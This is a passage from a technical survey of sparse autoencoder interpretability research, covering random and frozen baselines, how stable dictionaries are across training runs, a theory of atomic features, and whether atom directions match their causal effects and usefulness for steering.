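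Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen atoms are effectively random, because the chance that a given feature lies within the allowed range of any atom is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. The atoms therefore can't match arbitrary features closely, but they could still contain a substantial learned part. Stronger evidence comes from tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These two scores evidently don't require the atoms to move far, although the encoder was free to learn throughout.

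Fully trained atoms may also move little at first. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its atoms were still close to their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to a random dictionary.

Other tests separate trained and random dictionaries more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on the circuit that language models use to identify who receives something in a sentence. SAEs with frozen decoders were much worse than trained ones at controlling this circuit through a few atoms. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), removing single atoms had effects 2.1 times as large for a trained dictionary as for an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as large as for a soft-frozen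 one. The result depended on how tightly the baseline was frozen.

The advantage of training also depends on the data and the task. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder test to two sets of vectors that summarise satellite data. On one, Tessera, trained SAEs with an L0 of 16 explained about 92% of the variance, compared with 54% for the baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used codes to match related items in mathematics, computer code and biomedicine. Trained SAEs significantly beat a random encoder of the same width and average sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, though 11% of the random features never fired on a calibration sample.

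*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that random directions worked just as well as an SAE's features for detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned on examples. The method does detect fine-tuning, but its success isn't evidence that the SAE's features reflect the model's internal geometry.

The frozen baselines show that good scores on common metrics don't prove that an SAE has found a network's features. Trained SAEs still did better than random ones in most of the direct comparisons, so the baselines don't show that training brings no improvement. The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version instead describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

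### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another way to test an interpretability score is to train the SAE as usual on a randomised network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings, and also tested the models as they were before training. They then trained a TopK SAE on each version and had a language model explain 100 atoms per SAE.

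In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random embedding every time a token occurred. The explanations were then little better than chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because text already has a sparse structure, with each word occurring only occasionally, and random weights don't destroy it. If an input is x = Dz for a sparse code z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code with different directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

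Researchers who replied in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that single-token atoms are the easiest to explain, because a description like "activates on the word 'nature'" is simple to state and check. They also noted that Anthropic had tried SAEs on a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features but couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest.

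Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as we would expect if the atoms represented more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, don't correspond to individual input tokens, so a random network has less to pass on from its input.

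An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe that network correctly, since the network preserves which token it received and an atom for that token reflects this. However, a good explanation is not evidence that the network learned the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using randomised networks as a statistical null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is stronger in the trained network than random weights would produce. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found activity in a dead fish.

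The random-network control removes everything the model learned but lets the SAE adapt to what is left, whereas the frozen-dictionary control keeps what the model learned and limits how far the SAE can adapt. An atom that matters only because of training should outperform both controls.

### Giving more weight to the atoms that are used most

An average over atoms can hide problems even when no part of the dictionary is random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers should judge the dictionary as a whole by whether its atoms are "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, atoms and concepts would match one to one. They derive five criteria: no redundant atoms, no missing concepts, one concept per atom, no atoms that never fire, and few active atoms per input.

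Their main change to existing scores is to take account of dominance, an atom's share of the total activity in a code:

ρ_i(x) = |z_i(x)| / Σ_j |z_j(x)|.

In the code (6, 3, 1), the three atoms have dominances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their explanations score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.77, but weighting by dominance gives 0.66. The plain average is higher because it gives the most active atom, which has the lowest score, the same weight as the others.

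This matters because SAEs use their atoms very unevenly. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang tested had thousands of atoms or more, yet the ten most frequently active atoms supplied a median of 7.8% of the activity in each code, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The dominant atoms were systematically harder to explain and more likely to have near-duplicates.

Zhang and Wang also criticise explanation tests that use randomly chosen text. Their example is an atom that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and activates on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of including either, so the test would usually miss that the atom mixes two concepts. Korznikov and colleagues ensured that their tests included positive examples by choosing half of the texts from those that activated the atom.

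These criteria are better for judging whether people can work with a dictionary than whether it matches the network. They rely on concepts that people want to explain, and the network may use different ones. Zhang and Wang measure completeness partly by reconstruction, which the synthetic tests show can be high even when most features are missing. A low score can also result from the network itself, since the dense atoms that seem to change meaning with the text would be dominant and hard to explain even if the SAE had found their directions correctly.

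## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

If an SAE's atoms are real parts of a network's activations, a second SAE trained on the same network should find most of them again, even if it starts from different random weights, has more atoms or learns from different text. Researchers can run this test on real networks because it doesn't require a list of the true features. Agreement between dictionaries has ranged from almost none to over 90%, depending largely on their size and sparsity.

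### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained the two SAEs in their main pair, each with 32,768 atoms, on the outputs of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since atoms have no natural order, they paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired decoder directions and encoder directions separately, and counted an atom as shared if it got the same partner both times, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

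Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs separately on Pythia and found that they shared only 42% of their atoms. The threshold for a match was a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees but is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given atom. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in each SAE were still absent from the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

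The unmatched atoms were harder to explain on average, but some had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The atom paired with it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the same effect for individual atoms. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on the residual stream of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each atom had a match in another run, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average probability was about 75%. About 52% of atoms were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

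The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as stable ones and responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

An atom can fail to reappear because the second SAE missed the feature, or because it divided the same part of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, but atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When so many features share a plane, different sets of atoms can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Concepts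 with curved representations can cause the same ambiguity.

The unstable atoms of different runs also spanned similar subspaces in GPT-2. This is much weaker evidence than the plane, because those subspaces had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, and two sets of atoms could share a subspace that large without being alternative descriptions of the same few features.

### Sparsity and training data

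SAEs trained from different random seeds have fewer features in common when each activation may use more atoms. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, 64% of atoms were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. The activations have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 allows half as many active atoms as dimensions, and sparsity then does little to favour one dictionary over another. Most atoms in the k = 256 SAE were also rarely or never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

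Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had 76% to 81% stable atoms and fewer than 1% unstable ones. These SAEs explained 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs.

Agreement between dictionaries keeps increasing with more training data, long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The proportion of atoms that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for being shared rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction at 25 million was already generally very close to the reference. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists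 occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. Agreement might have been lower with different seeds.

Enough data might not remove the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, two SAEs will converge on the same atoms if all the best dictionaries contain the same features and training finds one of them. Neither condition is known to hold for a real network.

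The matches that do occur seem to be genuine. Lim and colleagues expected isolated atoms to be the most stable, but atoms with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often. These crowded atoms might have been matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. However, matched atoms were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while an atom's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

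### Changing the number of atoms

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They mainly used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, and compared them by stitching, which means adding an atom from a larger SAE, together with its encoder, to a smaller one. The reconstruction error usually falls if the smaller SAE has no close counterpart to the atom, because the atom supplies missing information. If there is a close counterpart, the error usually rises because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. They then remove the counterpart to complete a swap.

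Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 atoms of the smallest. One of these was active on "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest atoms in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. These new atoms aren't evidence against the network having a fixed set of features, since a larger dictionary can represent more of them.

A more serious problem is that some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in a smaller one, as a "red triangle" atom would resemble both "red" and "triangle". To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose inputs are the atoms of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 atoms in a GPT-2 SAE. For example, the atom for Albert Einstein was a sum of meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, Germany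 and words starting with E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms picked the atom's own description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

These results show that many atoms share interpretable parts, but not that the atoms are merely combinations of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A network might also have a separate Einstein feature and place it near "scientist" because it uses the two in similar ways.

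### Tying atoms to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make dictionaries for image models more stable by restricting where atoms can be. They measured stability as the average cosine between atoms from two dictionaries after the best one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret a value near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts surviving a change of seed, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that every atom was 57 degrees from its match.

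In an archetypal SAE, each atom is a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Averaging over every activation would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. They also allow a small correction, because the centres miss the most extreme activations. The dictionary, with one atom per row, is

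D = WC + Λ,

where C contains the centres, W the weights and Λ the corrections. Suppose there are two centres, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the atom (2.5, 1.5), but without a correction no weights give an atom along (1, 0). Each run therefore has fewer dictionaries to choose from. On DINOv2, stability rose from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for TopK).

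The constraint may not be the main reason for this improvement. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations first, so their average is zero and the region enclosed by the centres contains zero. If the centres spread in all directions around zero, a short enough atom can point in any direction and still satisfy the constraint. In the published pseudocode, the centres are fixed and every atom starts at one of them, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs might also agree more if they started from the same atoms.

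Separate evidence suggests that the archetypal atoms are better as well as more consistent. Fel and colleagues made images by combining four objects from a known set, then tested whether single atoms could detect each object. Accuracy on DINOv2 was 94% for the archetypal SAE with corrections and 81% for TopK.

### A theory in which features recur

In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the differences between SAEs are compatible with a single set of true features. The theory assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features with non-negative strengths. It also assumes that the feature directions don't overlap too much. Formally, if A contains the directions, there is a constant γ > 0 such that

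‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Two different sparse codes then always give different activations. Finally, the inputs must include every combination of K features, at sufficiently varied strengths.

Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. Any dictionary that meets the same overlap condition and represents every activation exactly needs at least K active atoms for some activations. If it has fewer atoms in total than there are features, some activations need at least 2K active atoms. If it has the same size and the same K as the true dictionary, the two are identical apart from the order of their atoms.

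With the blended "red triangle" atom, one atom per activation was enough only because there were three activations. If the strengths vary independently, the network also produces activations such as (4, 3) and (1, 5), which all point in different directions. No finite dictionary can then reconstruct every activation using one atom for each.

Real SAEs have errors and presumably have fewer atoms than the network has features. Peng and colleagues prove that, in this case, a growing dictionary recovers more and more features, starting with the most frequent. They call this the recovery principle. A dictionary with m atoms is guaranteed to include any feature that is frequent enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The guarantee applies only if the SAE uses the correct K, its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and no feature occurs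 only alongside another. The guarantee is weak. For instance, if a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of features it is guaranteed to include.

Hierarchies such as dogs and labradors don't meet the last requirement, so Peng and colleagues treat them separately. They assume that the narrower feature can be stronger than the broader one. If some labradors produced (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), the absorbed dictionary would need a coefficient of −1 for "dog", but an SAE's coefficients can't be negative. With enough atoms, an SAE should therefore have one atom that is active for all dogs and another for labradors, although their directions may differ from the network's.

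This leads to the unusual prediction that an atom for a general concept can disappear as an SAE gets larger, then return as it gets larger still. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet is a dog or a cat. An SAE with one atom available for these features will learn a mixture that is active for all pets. With two atoms, it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, including "pet".

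### Testing the theory from 512 to 131,072 atoms

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which summarise a whole text in one vector. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes on about 90 million such vectors from each model, raising k from 32 for the smallest dictionaries to 128 for the largest. They counted two atoms as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each atom only one match in another dictionary.

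Of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had matches in all five larger dictionaries. The table compares this persistence with the effect of a new seed for three Gemini SAEs.

| Atoms | Matched after a change of seed | Matched at every larger size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 atoms, moving to larger dictionaries reduces agreement little more than changing the seed does. The fraction of atoms shared between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, but the number shared rises from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856, as we would expect if larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed list of features. More frequent features were also more likely to persist.

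The next test varied the training text. SAEs with 16,384 atoms shared 26% to 59% of their atoms when trained on different collections, such as texts with and without Wikipedia data. PCA shared at most 15% of its directions, with a median of 1%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions depend on the variances in each collection and must be perpendicular. Some of the collections also overlapped, which raises the shared percentage for both methods. Comparing SAEs that differed only in their seed would have shown how much disagreement the text caused, but Peng and colleagues did not do this at this size.

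In the last test, Peng and colleagues looked for broad and narrow features together, using hierarchies based on the spelling of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the single atom that detected it best and scored that atom on new examples. Average scores at every level were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms.

Some broad features vanished and then returned as dictionaries grew. The atom that best detected words starting with "a" was active for 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in the one with 2,048 atoms, and 95% in the largest. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms (k) as the largest. In this case, splitting seems to have come from allowing too few active atoms, not from dictionary size alone.

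Peng and colleagues also find that an atom in a small dictionary can be a mixture of atoms from a large one. For instance, a "transform" atom in the SAE with 4,096 atoms combined the mathematical operation, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Conversely, Leask and colleagues broke the atoms of a large dictionary into parts that resembled the atoms of a small one. We can't learn which set of directions the network uses just by writing one set as sums of the other.

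### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies could come from differences in dictionary size relative to the dimension of the activations. Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs had 43 atoms per dimension, while the 4,096-atom dictionary for Gemini had 1.3. At 11 atoms per dimension, agreement between Gemini seeds fell to 54.5%. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, whereas Peng and colleagues compared only the decoder directions in these tests. A large, sparse dictionary trained on a language model's internal activations is therefore probably less stable than the 70% figure suggests.

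The type of activation may matter too. An embedding model has to put everything about a text into one vector that other software can search, but a residual stream also carries intermediate results for the next layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that agreement between dictionaries is necessary for reliable recovery of true features. But agreement doesn't guarantee recovery, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, two older methods based on matrix factorisation had a stability of about 0.93 but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance. Well-trained SAEs should also agree on the absorbed dictionary in the original dog and labrador example, whether or not the network has a general "dog" feature.

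Two runs can also learn the same atoms but produce different codes for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well using different atoms from the same dictionary, as could happen with the three features 120 degrees apart. Researchers who want to compare individual inputs across runs should therefore check the codes as well as the atoms.

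Still, an atom's stability is better evidence about a network than a good explanation of the atom. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, many atoms still had accurate explanations, but the fraction of stable atoms collapsed. The stable atoms in the trained model must therefore reflect something the network learned, even if they divide it differently than the network does.

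## Whether dictionary directions match their effects in the network

We can learn little about how the network works from an atom even if it reappears in every training run. The decoder sets the atom's direction, the encoder determines when it fires, and the effect of removing or adding it depends on the network's later layers, so these are three separate facts.

Even the decoder and encoder directions of one atom can differ. In the dictionary that absorbed dogs and labradors, the "dog" atom's decoder direction is (1, 0) and its encoder direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Zhang and Wang argue that such gaps are normal. An atom has to stay off for most activations, so training pushes its encoder direction towards being perpendicular to typical activations. The decoder direction only has to match what the atom adds to the reconstruction. They therefore use only decoder directions to look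 for duplicate atoms.

### Matched atoms that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether atoms that point along a known feature also fire when that feature is present. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the compressed activations, matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and presented each feature on its own 500 times.

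In a well-trained SAE with k = 4, the matched atoms for two features (9%) never fired, although their cosines with those features were above 0.999. In a degraded SAE with k = 13, the matched atoms for 17 features (77%) never fired. Bal's abstract gives the 77% as a share of features that matched at 0.90 or more, but it is a share of all 22 features. Only one of the 17 reached 0.90. The other 16 atoms pointed in different directions from their features, so it isn't surprising that they never fired.

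Bal then repeated the experiment with tighter control over numerical variation. In the degraded SAE, 18 features passed the threshold, and three of them (17%) had silent atoms. In the good SAE, two of 22 did, as before. The first degraded SAE had recovered only about a tenth of the features, so exact rates from a single training run are not very informative.

All five silent matches in the repeat involved pairs of features that point in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998 in the toy network. One atom lies along feature 1, and it also counts as a nearly perfect match for feature 8 because the matching ignores signs. Suppose feature 1 puts the activation at 1 along this atom and feature 8 puts it at −1. The encoder replaces negative scores with zero, so the atom fires for feature 1 but never for feature 8.

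Removing the atom therefore has no effect on feature 8, but adding it with a coefficient of −1 moves the activation to where feature 8 would put it, and the network responds as if feature 8 were present. Bal divided the resulting rise in the output for feature 8 by the average change in the other outputs and got 310, one of the highest ratios in the study. An atom can therefore steer a network towards a feature that the atom can't detect, although only with a negative coefficient, which the SAE never produces.

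These five cases mainly show the risk of ignoring signs. Korznikov and colleagues' recovery score keeps the sign, so none of the five would count as a match. With 128 atoms in eight dimensions, the dictionary may also have had another atom on the opposite side that did respond. SAEs on Gemma 2 often have such pairs.

Bal's second cause of silent atoms is competition for the k places in a TopK code, to which Bal attributes most of the original 17 cases. The clearest example, however, is a single feature in the repeat, with a cosine of 0.92. It was so close to both the matching threshold and the TopK cutoff that the Windows and Linux versions of the same software classified it differently.

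Among atoms that did fire, a higher cosine usually meant a more specific effect. For removal, the correlation between the cosine and the log of the effect ratio was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. Cosine similarity is therefore less informative for poor dictionaries, where researchers most need to be warned of problems.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. In place of true directions, Bal used the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the atom matched to one of them never fired. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. One atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may have too few separate directions, or the estimated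 directions may share something unrelated to the concepts. Prompts written from a common template produced more of these shared matches.

### What angles between atoms show

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for meaning in how the atoms are arranged. They first searched the atoms of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms, such as the one formed when the same direction turns "man" into "woman" and "king" into "queen". They found mostly noise.

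Li and colleagues suspected that irrelevant properties, such as word length, were hiding the parallelograms. For example, if activations had one coordinate for the step from country to capital and another for the number of letters, going from Austria to Vienna would be a change of (1, −1), and going from Switzerland to Bern would be a change of (1, −7). These changes have a cosine of 0.8 rather than 1, even though the relation is the same. Li and colleagues removed such properties with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate known groups, and the parallelograms became much clearer. However, the method uses the known relations to choose its directions, so some improvement was likely. Moreover, the clearer parallelograms were in the model's activations, so they aren't evidence of parallelograms among the dictionary's atoms.

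Clusters of atoms have better support. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of an SAE's 16,000 atoms fired within the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the atoms only by how they fired together and found that the groups also occupied different regions of activation space. For instance, atoms for code and mathematics lay close together. The overlap between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above chance. This rules out coincidence, but with thousands of atoms, even a loose relationship can be this far from chance.

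One explanation is that networks place features close together when they often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. Before the final ReLU, the output for word i is

‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i,

where f_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, w_j is that word's direction, and b_i is a constant. The sum is the interference from other words. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, interference was only a nuisance. But if "December" and "Christmas" have directions with an inner product of 0.3, the presence of "December" adds 0.3 to the output for "Christmas", which is helpful if the two words usually appear together.

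Prieto and colleagues found that the autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than on its own for 81% of the passages containing the word. Related words clustered most clearly when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. A small angle between two features may therefore reflect how often they occur together in text, even if later layers use them for different purposes.

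The SAE can also create small angles between atoms. Absorption tilts an atom towards another feature that is always present when the atom's own feature is, so it could produce some of the clusters that Li and colleagues found.

Neighbouring atoms may also depend on similar amounts of context. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how sensitive an atom's activity is to each token leading up to it, scaled these sensitivities to sum to 1, and calculated their entropy. An atom scores 0 bits if it depends on one token and 3 bits if it depends equally on eight. For six atoms with very different scores, each atom's ten nearest neighbours by decoder direction tended to have scores similar to its own. The sample is small, but the result suggests that directions carry some information about how the network computes a feature, as well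 as what the feature adds to the activation.

Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to give the compass direction between two US cities, and found that two directions in its embeddings held the cities' coordinates. To test directly whether the network used these two directions, they kept only those directions, and accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the two directions instead, accuracy fell to 22%.

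### Links between layers that cosine similarity misses

Researchers sometimes use decoder directions to trace features through a network. If an MLP atom points the same way as an atom in the next residual stream, the first may be the source of the second. Droste, Adriano and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026). They trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after one layer and on the output of that layer's MLP. They looked for triples in which an earlier residual atom and an MLP atom together predicted a later residual atom.

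They tested each triple by subtracting the MLP atom's contribution and running the SAE encoder on the altered residual stream. In 38,125 of the 262,735 triples (14.5%), this had a strong effect, changing the later atom's activity by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these triples, neither source atom had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later atom. With a threshold of 0.4, the figure was still 62%.

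Still, when the MLP atom and the later atom had a cosine of at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, a cosine cutoff of 0.7 missed a smaller share of the strong triples, 54%, and a cutoff of 0.4 missed 19%. We can therefore use a high cosine to find candidate links, but a low cosine doesn't rule one out.

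The misses are partly a result of comparing the wrong directions. The network does no further computation between the subtraction and the SAE's encoder. Removing an MLP atom with coefficient z_u and direction d_u therefore changes the later atom's score by

−z_u (w_t · d_u),

where w_t is the later atom's encoder direction. Decoder cosine compares d_u with the later atom's decoder direction instead. Suppose an MLP atom adds "labrador" along (0, 1). It is perpendicular to the decoder direction of the absorbed "dog" atom, but it lowers that atom's score by 1, because the encoder direction is (1, −1). Comparing encoder with decoder directions might recover many of the missing links, although these would partly describe the SAE's encoder rather than the network.

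The threshold for a strong effect may also be easier to reach than it seems. If a later atom fires with a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 1, so a drop from 10 to 8 would count as a strong effect.

### How the effect of one atom varies

Removing an atom always changes the activation along the same line, but the effect on the output can vary from text to text, because later layers are nonlinear and respond to the rest of the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for SAEs with about 65,000 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each text where an atom was active, they ran the model once on the SAE's reconstruction and once on that reconstruction without the atom. The atom's effect in that text is the difference between the two sets of logits, the scores the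 model gives to every possible next token.

They repeated this for up to 64 texts per atom and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. If the vectors all point the same way, their average pairwise cosine is close to 1. Otherwise, they may point in opposite directions along one line, form a few groups, stay within a low-dimensional subspace, or spread out with no simple pattern.

Hoang and colleagues compared "value-like" atoms, which relate to fixed information such as which country a city is in, with "pointer-like" atoms, which relate to an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They identified pointer-like atoms by choosing those active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the particular words were. These atoms clearly affect the model's output. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to give the right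 label. Removing nine pointer-like atoms of a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other atoms with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

But pointer-like atoms almost never had effects in a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues examined 239 cases across four tasks and three types of SAE, counting an atom again if it appeared in more than one task. The atom's effects followed a single direction in three cases and stayed within a low-dimensional subspace in another three. In the other 233, the effects were diffuse or fit none of these patterns.

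The atoms may still have a consistent function. Suppose an atom helps the model copy a word. Removing it lowers the logit for "apple" in one prompt and the logit for "car" in another. If we write the effects on these two logits as (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their cosine is zero, although the atom helps copy a word both times. A map of output tokens can't show this kind of consistency, because the affected token changes with the prompt.

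The value-like atoms had more structured effects. Of the 10,632 that Hoang and colleagues could analyse, some low-dimensional structure appeared in 14% for the ReLU SAE, 30% for Matryoshka and 36% for TopK. But only 25 atoms had effects in a single direction. Some of the value-like atoms may have little to do with countries, because the selection method picked nearly 20% of the ReLU dictionary for this one attribute. That method comes from the editing benchmark on which even the frozen random atoms of Korznikov and colleagues had some success.

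### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Steering usually means adding an atom's direction to the activation while the model writes:

x_steered = x + αm d,

where d is the atom, m is a typical large value of its coefficient and α sets the strength. The encoder affects only m, so when the atom normally fires hardly matters. Interpretability scores, on the other hand, are all about when it fires, so we should not expect the two to agree closely.

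In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. They used 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated how well each SAE's atoms steered the text towards a concept, and whether the text remained fluent and still followed the instructions. Kendall's tau between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, on a scale where 1 means the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 means they disagree on every pair. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about 65% of pairs.

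The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was not statistically significant at an L0 of 160 or more. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the interpretable atoms within one SAE steer better than its other atoms.

Wang and colleagues then selected atoms by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. This more than doubled the average steering score for each model, but the best average was only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of the gain may come from trying several subsets of atoms and keeping the one that steered best. Among the selected atoms, tau fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. According to the abstract, the correlation can become negative, but none of the negative values was significant.

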